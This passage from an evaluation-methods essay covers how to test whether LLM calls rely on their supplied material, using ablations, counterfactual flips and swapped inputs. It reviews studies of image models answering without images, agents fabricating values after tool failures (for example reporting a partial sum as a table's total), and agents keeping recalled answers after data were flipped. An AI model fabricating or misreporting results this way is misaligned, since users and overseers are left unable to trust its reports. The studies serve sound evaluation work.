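where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In words, ignoring the image costs exactly as much as the image would have added to what the question already reveals. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes 80% of the time, that is at most 0.72 bits. At 95% it is at most 0.29 bits, so there is little pressure on the model to look.

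In addition, ordinary training sets contain no examples with a missing or wrong image, so nothing in training penalizes a confident answer to such an input. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model in effect fills in the image most likely to accompany the question. This would also explain the alarming diagnoses, because people mostly collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong.

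The derivation about the loss is sound, but it shows only that training permits a model to ignore images. The experiment gives some support to the rest. It paired each of 1,000 questions with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Ten base models gave mirages on 45% to 88% of the inputs without a valid image. After training that included such inputs, with refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to between 3% and 18%. None of the remaining mirages were on black images, and most were on wrong images of the same kind. The models also began to refuse some valid images. Across four training runs of one model that differed only in random seed, the share of valid images refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

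### How much accuracy survives

Phantom-0, the set of 200 questions, measures whether a model answers without an image. Asadi and colleagues also measured how often such answers are correct, using existing tests with known answers. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six tests of image and video understanding. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests toward the upper end.

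These scores include lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM, one of the medical tests, has 2,000 questions with five options each, so random choice would earn 20%. GPT-5.1 got 877 questions (43.9%) right without images and 65.5% right with them, for a score of 43.9 / 65.5, or 67%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers the score to 23.9 / 45.5, or 53%. Gemini 3 Pro got 37.9% right without images and 77.8% with them, so the same correction lowers its score from 49% to 31%. Even before the correction, images added 39.9 points to Gemini's accuracy, slightly more than the 37.9% it achieved without them, although Asadi and colleagues report the opposite for every model and test.

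They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat all the large image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

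This experiment seriously undermines the test, since the wording of its questions and answer options must give away many of the answers. It is much weaker evidence about the large image models, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same type and learned their patterns. The experiment doesn't show that a larger model given an X-ray relied on those patterns, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

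The amount of leakage also varies a lot between domains. Across the ten domains Ahmed and colleagues used, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. One can therefore learn little about a leaf that reads X-rays by ablating a leaf that reads invoices, even if both use the same model.

### When the prompt admits that the image is gone

Test designers often look for leaked answers by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Using GPT-5.1, Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told the model that the image was no longer there, instructed it to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge", and asked it to write its reason.

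Accuracy was lower on all three tests when the model was told to guess than when the material was removed without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better with silent removal in 23 subjects and better when told to guess in five, with two ties. The questions were identical, so the model must have been able to use information in them that it did not use when asked to guess.

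Asadi and colleagues propose that the model draws on hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as though an image is present, and reasons more cautiously from the text when it is told the image is missing. They did not examine the model's internals, and they describe this explanation as an inference. The added instruction also announced the removal, asked for a guess and asked for a reason, and any of these might have lowered the score.

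The drop matters for how an ablation is worded, whichever part was responsible. In ordinary use, nobody tells a leaf that it is about to ignore its document, so the ablated leaf should receive the same instructions as usual and no hint that its material was removed. Suppose a leaf scores 90% with its material, 70% after silent removal and 55% when told to guess. Telling it to guess would overstate its dependence on the material, at 35 percentage points instead of 20.

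Announcing the removal is still useful for checking whether a leaf reports missing material when the prompt makes its absence obvious. A developer who wants to let the leaf answer "cannot tell" should add that option to both the original and the ablated prompt. If only the ablated prompt included it, a change in the output could come from either the added option or the missing material.

### Tools that return nothing

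Some ablations happen by accident. When a database query returns nothing or a file fails to open, the next call runs without its material, and the trace records the call's output. A developer can search old traces for such calls before running any experiment. In *From Evidence to Action*, agents whose record was unavailable still acted in about half of the runs.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this situation with 1,024 requests for exact values such as an account balance or a stock count. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. The main prompt told the model to base its answer on the value returned. Sethi and colleagues counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. On the 688 requests that the tool was supposed to be able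 to answer, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what came back:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field absent | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
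| Status "error", from a server fault or a timeout | 0.0% |

The two highest rates should be read with care because Sethi and colleagues also counted a response as a fabrication if it repeated the redaction mark or the garbled characters as the answer. A user would probably notice that a balance of "#Zx!!" is wrong. The fifth row is closest to an ordinary ablation, and its rate is much lower. However, all the accounts and products were fictional, so the model had no prior about their values. A leaf asked whether a trial used a placebo does have a prior, so it may be more likely to answer from an empty result.

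The contrast with the last row is more informative. The model never gave a dishonest response when the tool reported an error, so the problem was mostly that it didn't notice failures the tool hadn't reported. Adding an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer, with a list of what counts as failure, reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a named way to report failure only reduced them to between 4.5% and 6.5%. However, every result in the main test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Because Ahmed and colleagues saw models refuse valid images, anyone using this instruction should also test it on usable results.

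*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks with real files and databases, each designed so that the agent could recover another way. Four agents went through 2,100 runs with injected faults. The agent confidently asserted a wrong or unsupported result at the end of 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model.

One of their experiments kept the fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit message that the data was unavailable. In a typical failure after a partial result, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total for the whole table. The correct total was 48,750. An answer like this depends entirely on what the tool returned, so a test of input dependence would not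 catch it.

The share of runs in which agents admitted failure was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 23% to 25%, but the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% after a partial result to 60.5% after an explicit denial. This suggests that a clear message prompted the agents to look elsewhere. Sethi and colleagues found that a denial brought fabrication to zero, but it did not do so here. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did in 33% of runs. Agents in a long task have other data from which to build an answer.

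An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but did not reduce it for partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents had not detected that anything was missing. For a leaf, it is therefore safer to have ordinary code check for an empty or truncated document and report the problem in plain words than to rely on the model to detect it.

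### A leaf that does well without its material

Suppose the invented placebo leaf answers yes whenever it receives no methods section. Since 80% of the trials used a placebo, its accuracy without the section is 80%. The faulty leaf, which reads the section on 60% of its calls, scores 89% when given it, so the ratio used in the mirage score is 0.80 / 0.89 = 0.90. For a leaf that reads the section every time, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. A developer who saw either ratio alone would probably conclude that the leaf hardly uses its material, which would be completely wrong for the second leaf.

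The ratio mostly reflects the base rate. In a field where only 20% of trials use a placebo, the leaf that always reads would have a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21, without any change in how it works. The faulty leaf's ratio would be 0.20 / 0.65 = 0.31.

Researchers had this argument years earlier about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts, or does neither to another (the hypothesis). In 2018, several groups found that models trained on the hypothesis alone, called partial-input baselines, did far better than chance. Unlike an ablated leaf, a partial-input baseline is trained from scratch on the reduced input, so it measures how well that input predicts the answer, not how an existing model behaves. Many people nevertheless took strong baselines as a sign that models trained on both sentences had learned to ignore the premise.

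Srikanth and Rudinger tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They trained RoBERTa models with and without the context. On SNLI, a standard dataset, accuracy was 70% without the premise and 91% with it. On a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, the figures were 65% and 82%. The ratios are 0.77 and 0.79, well within the range that Asadi and colleagues reported for image models.

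They then selected examples that a model could get right from the target sentence alone or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the context of 600 of them by hand so that a different answer became correct. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer. The full-input models gave the new answer about three times out of four. Their accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight types of change, and 42% for the eighth, which changed "neither" to "supports".

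So these models did use the context, even though they could often have done without it on this data. They did not use it every time, and scores in the seventies suggest that the familiar wording still influenced their answers. RoBERTa is also a small, old model trained specifically for this task, but for any model, strong performance without the input shows only that the model could ignore it.

An ablation can still help to find the cases where ignoring the material would matter. Without a methods section, the placebo leaf always answers yes, which is wrong for the 20% of trials that had no placebo. On those trials alone, the leaf that always reads is 95% accurate and the faulty one is 57% accurate, a gap as wide as the one on the edited open-label documents. A set of 48 trials contains about ten such trials, of which the first leaf would get nine or ten right and the second five or six.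 This difference is much clearer than the one in overall accuracy, and measuring it requires no new documents.

Asadi and colleagues use the same idea in a procedure called B-Clean. They remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without images, then test the models with images on the rest. On three tests, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions. Some of the removed questions had leaked answers, but models got many others right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, compared with 61.5% on the full set. That is below the 20% expected from random choice, perhaps because the model often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image.

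*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares whole responses with and without the image, then looks for the difference inside the model. Comparing responses this way also gives only indirect evidence about any single call, because a leaf that reads its section may still return the answer it would have given without the section.

### A leaf that does badly without its material

A partial-input baseline's failure also doesn't show that a data set is sound. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built data sets on which such a baseline fails but a model with the full input can easily cheat. For one of them, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different answer, and replaced its premise with the name of that answer: "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". Because each hypothesis appears once with every answer, a model that sees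 only the hypothesis cannot do better than chance, while a model that also sees the premise can score 100% by copying it.

A baseline given only the premise would expose that trick, so their second data set hides the answer in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. For example, A in the premise means "supports" if the hypothesis contains B, but "contradicts" if it contains F. Neither sentence reveals the answer by itself, but a model given both can always get it from the code words without understanding either sentence.

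Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. A BERT model reached 88.28% accuracy with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples previously considered hard. In one example, the hypothesis stated that a young boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in these captions, so "contradiction" was a good bet, even though the presence of a camera doesn't establish whether a boy is crying.

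A leaf could take the same kind of shortcut with a methods section by answering yes whenever the word "placebo" appears. Removing the section would change its answers, and its accuracy on ordinary trials would be high, because papers on placebo-controlled trials nearly always use the word. But it would also answer yes to a section in which the investigators report deciding against a placebo.

A leaf might pass an ablation without using the content of the text. If it reports a missing section when the slot is empty and otherwise answers yes, every ablated run will produce a different response from the original. Detecting that the document is missing is good behavior, but the leaf would still answer yes to any document. Catching this failure requires filling the slot with a methods section for which the correct answer is no.

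## Counterfactual edits: changing what the material says

A counterfactual edit makes a specific change to a leaf's material and leaves the rest of the call as it was. The placebo leaf still receives a methods section, unlike in an ablation, but the section describes a slightly different trial. The edited call is therefore closer to ordinary use than an ablated one.

### Three edits and the answers they call for

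Suppose a methods section describes a placebo, so that the correct answer is yes. The table shows three ways to edit it.

| Edit | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Rename the hospitals and reword the sentences about the placebo | "Yes", as before |
| Withdrawal | Delete everything that reveals what the comparison group received | "Cannot tell" |
| Flip | Rewrite the section so that the comparison group knowingly received no treatment | "No" |

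Metamorphic testing and contrast sets are older methods that work the same way. In metamorphic testing, software engineers change a program's input and check that the output changes as it should. Contrast sets are groups of nearly identical language examples with different correct answers.

The null edit checks for a leaf whose answers change whenever the text does. Some answers change even when the same call runs twice, so the developer should compare how often answers change after a null edit with how often they change when the call is repeated on the same text.

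The correct response is less obvious when an edit removes evidence. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one passage names the founder of a museum and another gives her birthplace. Without the second passage, a model can still name the founder but should report that the text does not establish her birth city. Naming a different city would be as unfounded as repeating the old one. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) applies this standard to models that check claims. A model that switches from "support" to "refute" when evidence is removed is guessing, because the right label is "not enough info". Such switches were rare, and the highest rate was 2.98%. As in an ablation, both versions of the prompt need a "cannot tell" option.

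A flip is usually the most informative edit, because a leaf that answers from its prior gives the old answer and a leaf that uses the section gives the new one. Developers can also apply these edits to an intermediate result that one leaf passes to another.

### Building a flip with a known answer

It is easy to get a flip wrong by leaving in other sentences that contradict it. Suppose a methods section states that patients received either a drug or matching placebo tablets, and two later sentences say that neither patients nor doctors knew who got which and that a pharmacist prepared the placebo. An edit that changes only the first sentence makes the section contradict itself. A leaf that still answers yes may have ignored the section, or it may have read all three sentences and followed the two unchanged ones.

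Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, describe a six-step procedure for editing scientific papers. For this section it would go as follows:

1. Mark the sentences that contain the evidence and every sentence that depends on them, including those about the doctors and the pharmacist.
2. Put the answer in a fixed form, here yes or no, and find the smallest statement that determines it.
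3. Choose a plausible replacement of the same kind, such as "no additional treatment" for "matching placebo tablets".
4. Rewrite the dependent sentences to fit and leave everything else alone, including headings and citations.
5. Check automatically that the answer has changed, that nothing still supports the old one and that the edit has introduced no contradiction. A verifier that sees only the document must reach the new answer.
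6. Have a person review both versions without seeing any model's output. Once testing has begun, discard ambiguous pairs instead of repairing them.

The same procedure works for other kinds of answers. An editor can replace one method's name with another, change a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4, or reverse which of two systems did better.

Contradictory material is also a legitimate test, but it calls for a different response. Deswal (2026) deliberately inserted contradictions in *EviScope* so that the model should decline to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash still answered in 5% of those cases.

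The verifier in step 5 also protects against mistakes in logic. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, a model told that not all of six sensors had passed a test concluded that some had, though the statement would also be true if none had. A person writing a flip could easily make the same error and then mark a correct leaf as wrong.

The wording of a flip matters too. Reppert and colleagues tried a keyword rule on the placebo task that answered no if the paper contained words like "open-label", and otherwise answered yes if it contained words like "placebo". The rule classified 94% of trials correctly, only slightly fewer than their full program, and it would pass any flip that inserts the word "open-label". Some flips should therefore describe an open trial without using that word, and some should keep the word "placebo", for example in a sentence explaining why the investigators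 decided against using a placebo.

Xu and colleagues used their flips to study a common way of training small models, in which a "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model guides it at every word. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter student answered 49.0% of questions correctly from the original papers and 44.5% from the flipped ones. After training, it scored 52.4% on the originals and 39.2% on the flips. Among the questions it answered correctly from the original paper, the share where it kept the old answer after the flip rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. These two shares cover slightly different sets of questions, since the student was right on different ones before and after training, but flipped accuracy was measured on the same questions both times.

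Training did the most damage on questions where the student already favored the original answer without seeing any document. In the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, the student kept the original answer 29% of the time before training and 49% after. In the quarter where it was weakest, the rate rose from 12% to 17%. A developer who measured only the trained leaf's ordinary accuracy would have seen an improvement.

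### Why reading one run is not enough

Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no single run can certify that an answer came from the data. For any record of an agent's steps and final answer, one can describe two agents that would both produce that record from the original data, only one of which would change its answer if someone flipped the data. An evaluator that sees only the original record cannot tell the two agents apart and must give them the same score.

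This rules out certainty, but the two agents are still not equally plausible. If a record contains code that computes an average from a file and an answer that matches the result, the agent probably used the file. A leaf call leaves no such intermediate steps, so the argument is much stronger there.

Xu and colleagues prove something similar about whole test sets. If every question appears with only one document, a rule that sees only the question can reproduce every answer of a model that reads the documents. If each question is instead paired with two documents that support different answers, a fixed rule that ignores the documents gives the same answer for both and is right at most half the time. A placebo leaf that always answers yes would score 50% on such pairs, even if 95% of ordinary trials used a placebo.

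### Editing the data behind a biology question

Zhang and Li tested agents that analyze biological data by writing and running code. They took most of their questions from BAISBench, which includes 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies of individual cells. Only 22 of these could be decided by one calculation on the supplied data, and Zhang and Li dropped four of the 22 because the data did not support the official answer. They added four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark that uses synthetic genetic data, to the remaining 18.

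Each question needs a reference statistic, a calculation chosen in advance that identifies the answer the data support. One question asks which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value and is also the official answer.

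For the null edit, Zhang and Li shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors, which left the statistic unchanged. For the withdrawal, they deleted PECAM1. For the flip, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now supported PAX7. They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

Something other than the data can also reveal an edit. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original values. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the unedited one, through a single program that removed the summaries and wrote uniform headers. In a text system, an abstract or an earlier summary that still describes the original trial might reveal the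 edit in the same way.

To define the measures, write *y*(original), *y*(null), *y*(withdrawn) and *y*(flipped) for the agent's answers to the four versions, *k* for the official answer, and *k′* for the answer that the flipped data support. Then:

- invariance = P[*y*(null) = *y*(original)]
- response to withdrawal = P[*y*(withdrawn) ≠ *y*(original), or the agent reports that the data do not support an answer]
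- response to a flip = P[*y*(flipped) = *k′*]

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the probability that, on the same question, the agent originally answers correctly, responds to the withdrawal, and follows the flip. A stricter version counts only an explicit report as a response to the withdrawal, because a changed answer could be another guess.

The same comparison sorts the correct answers into groups:

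| Group | After the withdrawal | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes the answer or reports missing evidence | Gives the new answer |
| Eliminated | Keeps the old answer, with no such report | Gives the new answer |
| Recalled | Keeps the old answer, with no such report | Keeps the old answer |

A few correct answers fit none of these groups. For example, the agent may report missing evidence after the withdrawal but keep its old answer after the flip. Deleting the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others, so an agent can still reach an answer by elimination.

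On the tendon question, all sixteen runs gave the correct answer with the original data. Three were classed as derived, two as eliminated and eleven as recalled, so the evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%. These groups are based on patterns of answers and may not match the actual reasoning. When PECAM1 was missing, Claude Opus 5.5 noted this and chose it anyway as "the only option left". This was reasoning by elimination, but Opus also chose PECAM1 after the flip, so its runs were classed as recalled.

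### Most of the accuracy did not need the data

Zhang and Li tested three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI. They ran each model three times on each version of each question. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 once per version in Biomni, a biomedical research system. The agents had no web access. The table shows the results on the 18 questions.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flips followed | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
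|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. Null edits did not explain the difference, because answers to the original and null versions agreed 98% of the time, the same rate as answers from two runs on the original.

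After a withdrawal, these agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not decide the question. In 84% of those runs they selected the official answer anyway, since the format required a choice. After a flip, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. Under the stricter measure, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

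Evidence-grounded accuracy requires the right answer on three separate runs, so it can be much lower than the share of runs that used the data. The invented placebo leaf reads its section on 60% of calls. Suppose it also reports missing evidence whenever it reads a section that has none. For a trial with a placebo, it answers the original correctly 97% of the time, responds to the withdrawal 60% of the time and follows the flip 57% of the time. If the runs are independent, its evidence-grounded accuracy is 0.97 × 0.6 × 0.57 = 33%, compared with its 60% reading rate.

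### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it cannot analyze the data or because it already has an answer in mind. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that involved named genes and replaced each name with a meaningless code, in the data as well as the question. The evidence stayed the same, but an agent could no longer use what it knew about PECAM1. The results for the Claude agents were:

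| Measure | Gene names visible | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Flips followed | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |
| Credit for the official answer after a withdrawal | 79% | 52% |

The agents could clearly do the analysis, since they followed nearly all the flips once the names were removed, and their accuracy on the original data hardly changed. They could still answer by elimination, which explains much of the credit in the last row. One agent wrote that it had chosen gene G21386 by elimination because that gene was absent from the data.

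Comparing individual runs gives less support to the idea that remembered answers keep agents from following the data. Agents followed 62% of flips when they had answered the question correctly without data and 57% when they had not. If memory simply competed with the data, the first rate would be lower than the second. The experiment with hidden names is better evidence because it changes the names and keeps the question and data the same.

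On the four synthetic problems, the agents had little to remember. Zhang and Li checked whether each agent's answer changed in the way the flip implied, even if the original answer was wrong. It did in 53% of cases, while two runs on identical data agreed in 47%. The agents' accuracy on these problems was low mainly because they struggled with the analysis, not because they didn't follow the data.

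For a leaf that reads documents, replacing real names with made-up ones can be an easy diagnostic. If the leaf's answers follow flips in the text only when the drug and the trial have made-up names, the leaf can read the section but often relies on what it learned in training.

### Scores that reward ignoring the evidence

The benchmark's own score cannot show this because it compares every answer with the original key. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. After a flip, an agent that kept the old answer got full marks and one that followed the data got none.

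Zhang and Li measured this with the probability that a run that followed the flip outscored one that did not, counting ties as half. This probability should be close to 1 for a useful score and 0.5 for one that does not distinguish the two kinds of run. For the benchmark's score, it was 0.11. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol to judge the agents' work, including the steps of the analysis, and the results were similar, at 0.12 and 0.10.

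The judges had the original key and did not know about the edits, so their agreement with the key is not surprising. But many ordinary judges work under the same conditions. The figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73 with added instructions that matching the key was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. A judge with these instructions still gave some credit for answers to withdrawn data.

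One of the synthetic problems shows the opposite error. Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 from the original data and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Its estimate reversed exactly with the swap, but it was outside the permitted margin both times and scored zero, the same score it would have received if Opus had ignored the swap.

The simplest repair was to let the agents decline to answer. Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to every version of the 18 questions. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and 6% of flip runs. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31% after a withdrawal, but only from 30% to 21% after a flip. The smaller effect on flips is reasonable, since flipped data are sufficient for an answer. The extra option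 therefore helps when evidence is missing but does little when a leaf ignores the evidence it has.

### Is it wrong to distrust flipped data?

The study is small. Its main results come from 18 questions selected because one calculation could decide them, and the 95% interval for the share of flips that Opus followed is 39% to 80%. The forced choice also makes the withdrawal results look worse than they might in a system that lets its agents decline to answer.

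A more serious objection is that a good scientist should sometimes reject data that contradict established biology. PAX7 is a well-known marker of muscle stem cells, so if it appeared to mark the lining of blood vessels, a biologist would suspect that someone had mixed up the labels. In another flip, Sonnet found that the gene RHO was most active in cone cells instead of rod cells, concluded that the column was probably mislabeled, and answered "rods". It was right about the mislabeling, because Zhang and Li had moved the values.

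They reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, which a careful analyst would have reported. Agents also did only slightly better on flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, following 67% of them. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents were being careful, but it does not settle how many of the failures were faults. Hiding the gene names also removes the reason for suspicion, so the rise from 58% to 93% fits justified distrust as well as it fits recall.

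The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. The tendon question asks which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and editing a file cannot change what the original researchers did. Someone reading it literally could reasonably answer PECAM1 whatever the file contained.

A developer can avoid much of this ambiguity in a leaf by asking in the prompt what the supplied section supports and including a separate output field for suspected errors. Flips should also produce plausible text. For example, a trial without a placebo is plausible, so if a leaf is given a section describing one and still answers that a placebo was used, the error can't be attributed to the section being hard to believe.

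### Deleting evidence and retracting it

A developer can withdraw evidence by deleting it and running a new call, or by leaving it in the conversation and telling the model to disregard it. The second method is common, for example when a user corrects an earlier message.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested withdrawal by instruction on ten open models. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B 9 and C 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score.

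The models almost always chose correctly at first. After the retraction, they averaged 46.7% when the original choice was still right and 93.1% when a different candidate had the highest score. The second figure overstates how well the models revised, because some mostly just abandoned their first choice. Mistral-7B scored 92.6% when the answer had to change and 5.4% when it had to stay the same. Others handled both cases well; Qwen3-32B scored 100% and 97.8%.

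Asking for a brief reason before the answer raised average accuracy on unchanged answers to 74.5%. The remaining mistakes often came from treating the retraction as removing the candidate altogether. In one case, Gemma 3 27B chose a candidate with "the highest score at 774", although the candidate who had lost priority scored 837. Instructions to reconsider the remaining evidence helped less, raising accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of 3.2 points across four tasks. Training on the priority task made the tested models almost perfect at it, but improved accuracy on unchanged answers in the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points.

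The direction of the effect varied. In a task about tracking people's locations, the models did somewhat better when the answer stayed the same (64.5%) than when it changed (56.4%).

Park and colleagues did not compare these results with deletion, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the instruction. There is good reason to expect that some of it did. After a deletion, the new call contains neither the evidence nor the model's earlier answer, and nothing suggests that the answer should change. A retraction requires the model to ignore a sentence it can still see, and the announcement may act as a framing cue. Earlier scores had that effect on a judge even when Kapetanovic and colleagues told it to disregard them.

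Deletion in a fresh call is therefore the cleaner test of whether a leaf depends on its evidence. Retraction tests a different skill, which matters if the program sends corrections during a conversation. In both cases, the developer has to work out what the remaining evidence supports. If a methods section describes the placebo in two places, deleting one is a null edit, and a leaf that switches to "cannot tell" is wrong.

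### Crossing the material with the framing

A flip shows how an answer responds to the material under one wording of the request. To find out whether the wording also affects the answer, a developer can run the same two documents with each of two wordings.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems with counterfactual edits in *RAG-Stress*. They took questions that each system answered correctly without documents, then edited one assertion in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They used two instructions: the first told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the second allowed it to prefer its own knowledge. In one example, the model changed its answer from the video game Tomb Raider to Uncharted under the first instruction but kept Tomb Raider under the second.

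Across three question sets, the strict instruction raised the share of answers that followed the edit by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points. On the first set, for example, GPT-5.6 followed 20.4% of edits near the beginning of the passage under the strict instruction and 7.9% under the permissive one. Under the strict instruction, the average on that set was 37.0% for edits near the end of the passage and 30.3% for those in the middle, so a fair comparison keeps the edit in the same place.

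Even the strict rates are low. The models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always answered from the document when told to use nothing else, but that document was a single sentence. Zhou and colleagues changed one assertion in a longer passage, and the rest of the passage may still have fitted the original answer. If so, the models' apparent resistance is partly due to incomplete edits.

For the placebo leaf, the test needs one methods section that describes a placebo and a flipped version that describes an open-label trial. The neutral request asks, "Did this trial use a placebo?" The leading request adds "In this placebo-controlled trial" at the start, as an earlier step in the program might. Suppose that repeated runs give these rates of yes answers:

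| Request | Placebo text | Open-label text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97% | 43% |
| Leading | 98.5% | 71.5% |

These rates can be turned into an estimate of how often the leaf reads. As before, *r* is the share of calls on which it reads the section and *a* its accuracy when it does, whichever answer is correct. Assume that it says yes whenever it does not read. Then:

P(yes | placebo text) = *ra* + (1 − *r*)

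P(yes | open-label text) = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the calls on which the leaf did not read and leaves *r*(2*a* − 1). The reading share is therefore:

*r* = [P(yes | placebo text) − P(yes | open-label text)] / (2*a* − 1)

With *a* = 0.95, the reading share is (0.97 − 0.43) / 0.9 = 0.6 for the neutral request and (0.985 − 0.715) / 0.9 = 0.3 for the leading request, so a single phrase halved it.

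The rate of yes answers rises by only 1.5 points on trials that used a placebo, but by 28.5 points on the open-label text. In a collection where 80% of trials used a placebo, the leaf's overall accuracy would fall from 89% to 84.5%, which a developer might attribute to chance.

Adding the rates of "no" for the two texts checks the assumption that the leaf always says yes when it does not read. If the assumption holds, every "no" comes from a call on which the leaf did read, so the sum should also equal *r*. With the neutral request it does, since 0.03 + 0.57 = 0.6. If the leaf instead said yes on only 70% of the calls where it did not read, it would answer yes to 85% of placebo texts and 31% of open-label texts. The main formula would still give 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, because the unread calls cancel out as long as they produce yes at the same rate for both texts. But the rates of "no" would add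 up to 0.15 + 0.69 = 0.84, which would show that the assumption was wrong.

To use the formula, the developer also has to estimate *a* separately, for instance from calls in which the section is one short, explicit sentence and the names are made up. If *a* is unknown, the difference between the two rates is still a lower limit on *r*, because 2*a* − 1 cannot exceed 1. For the neutral request, that limit is 54%.

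The reading share summarizes behavior across calls and does not show what happened on any particular call. A leaf that reads the section every time but needs stronger evidence to answer "no" after the leading phrase could produce the same four rates. Either way, the phrase makes the answers depend less on the section, so the developer should remove it.

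## Swapped inputs, and how many runs a verdict needs

A leaf can react to a document without using its content. Any text in the slot lengthens the prompt and implies that the program found something, which may make the model answer more confidently. An ablation removes these side effects along with the content, so a change in the answers could come from either.

A swapped input is material of the same form taken from another case, such as the methods section of a different trial. It changes the content but keeps the side effects. The placebo leaf still receives a heading and a few hundred words of clinical prose, but from the wrong trial.

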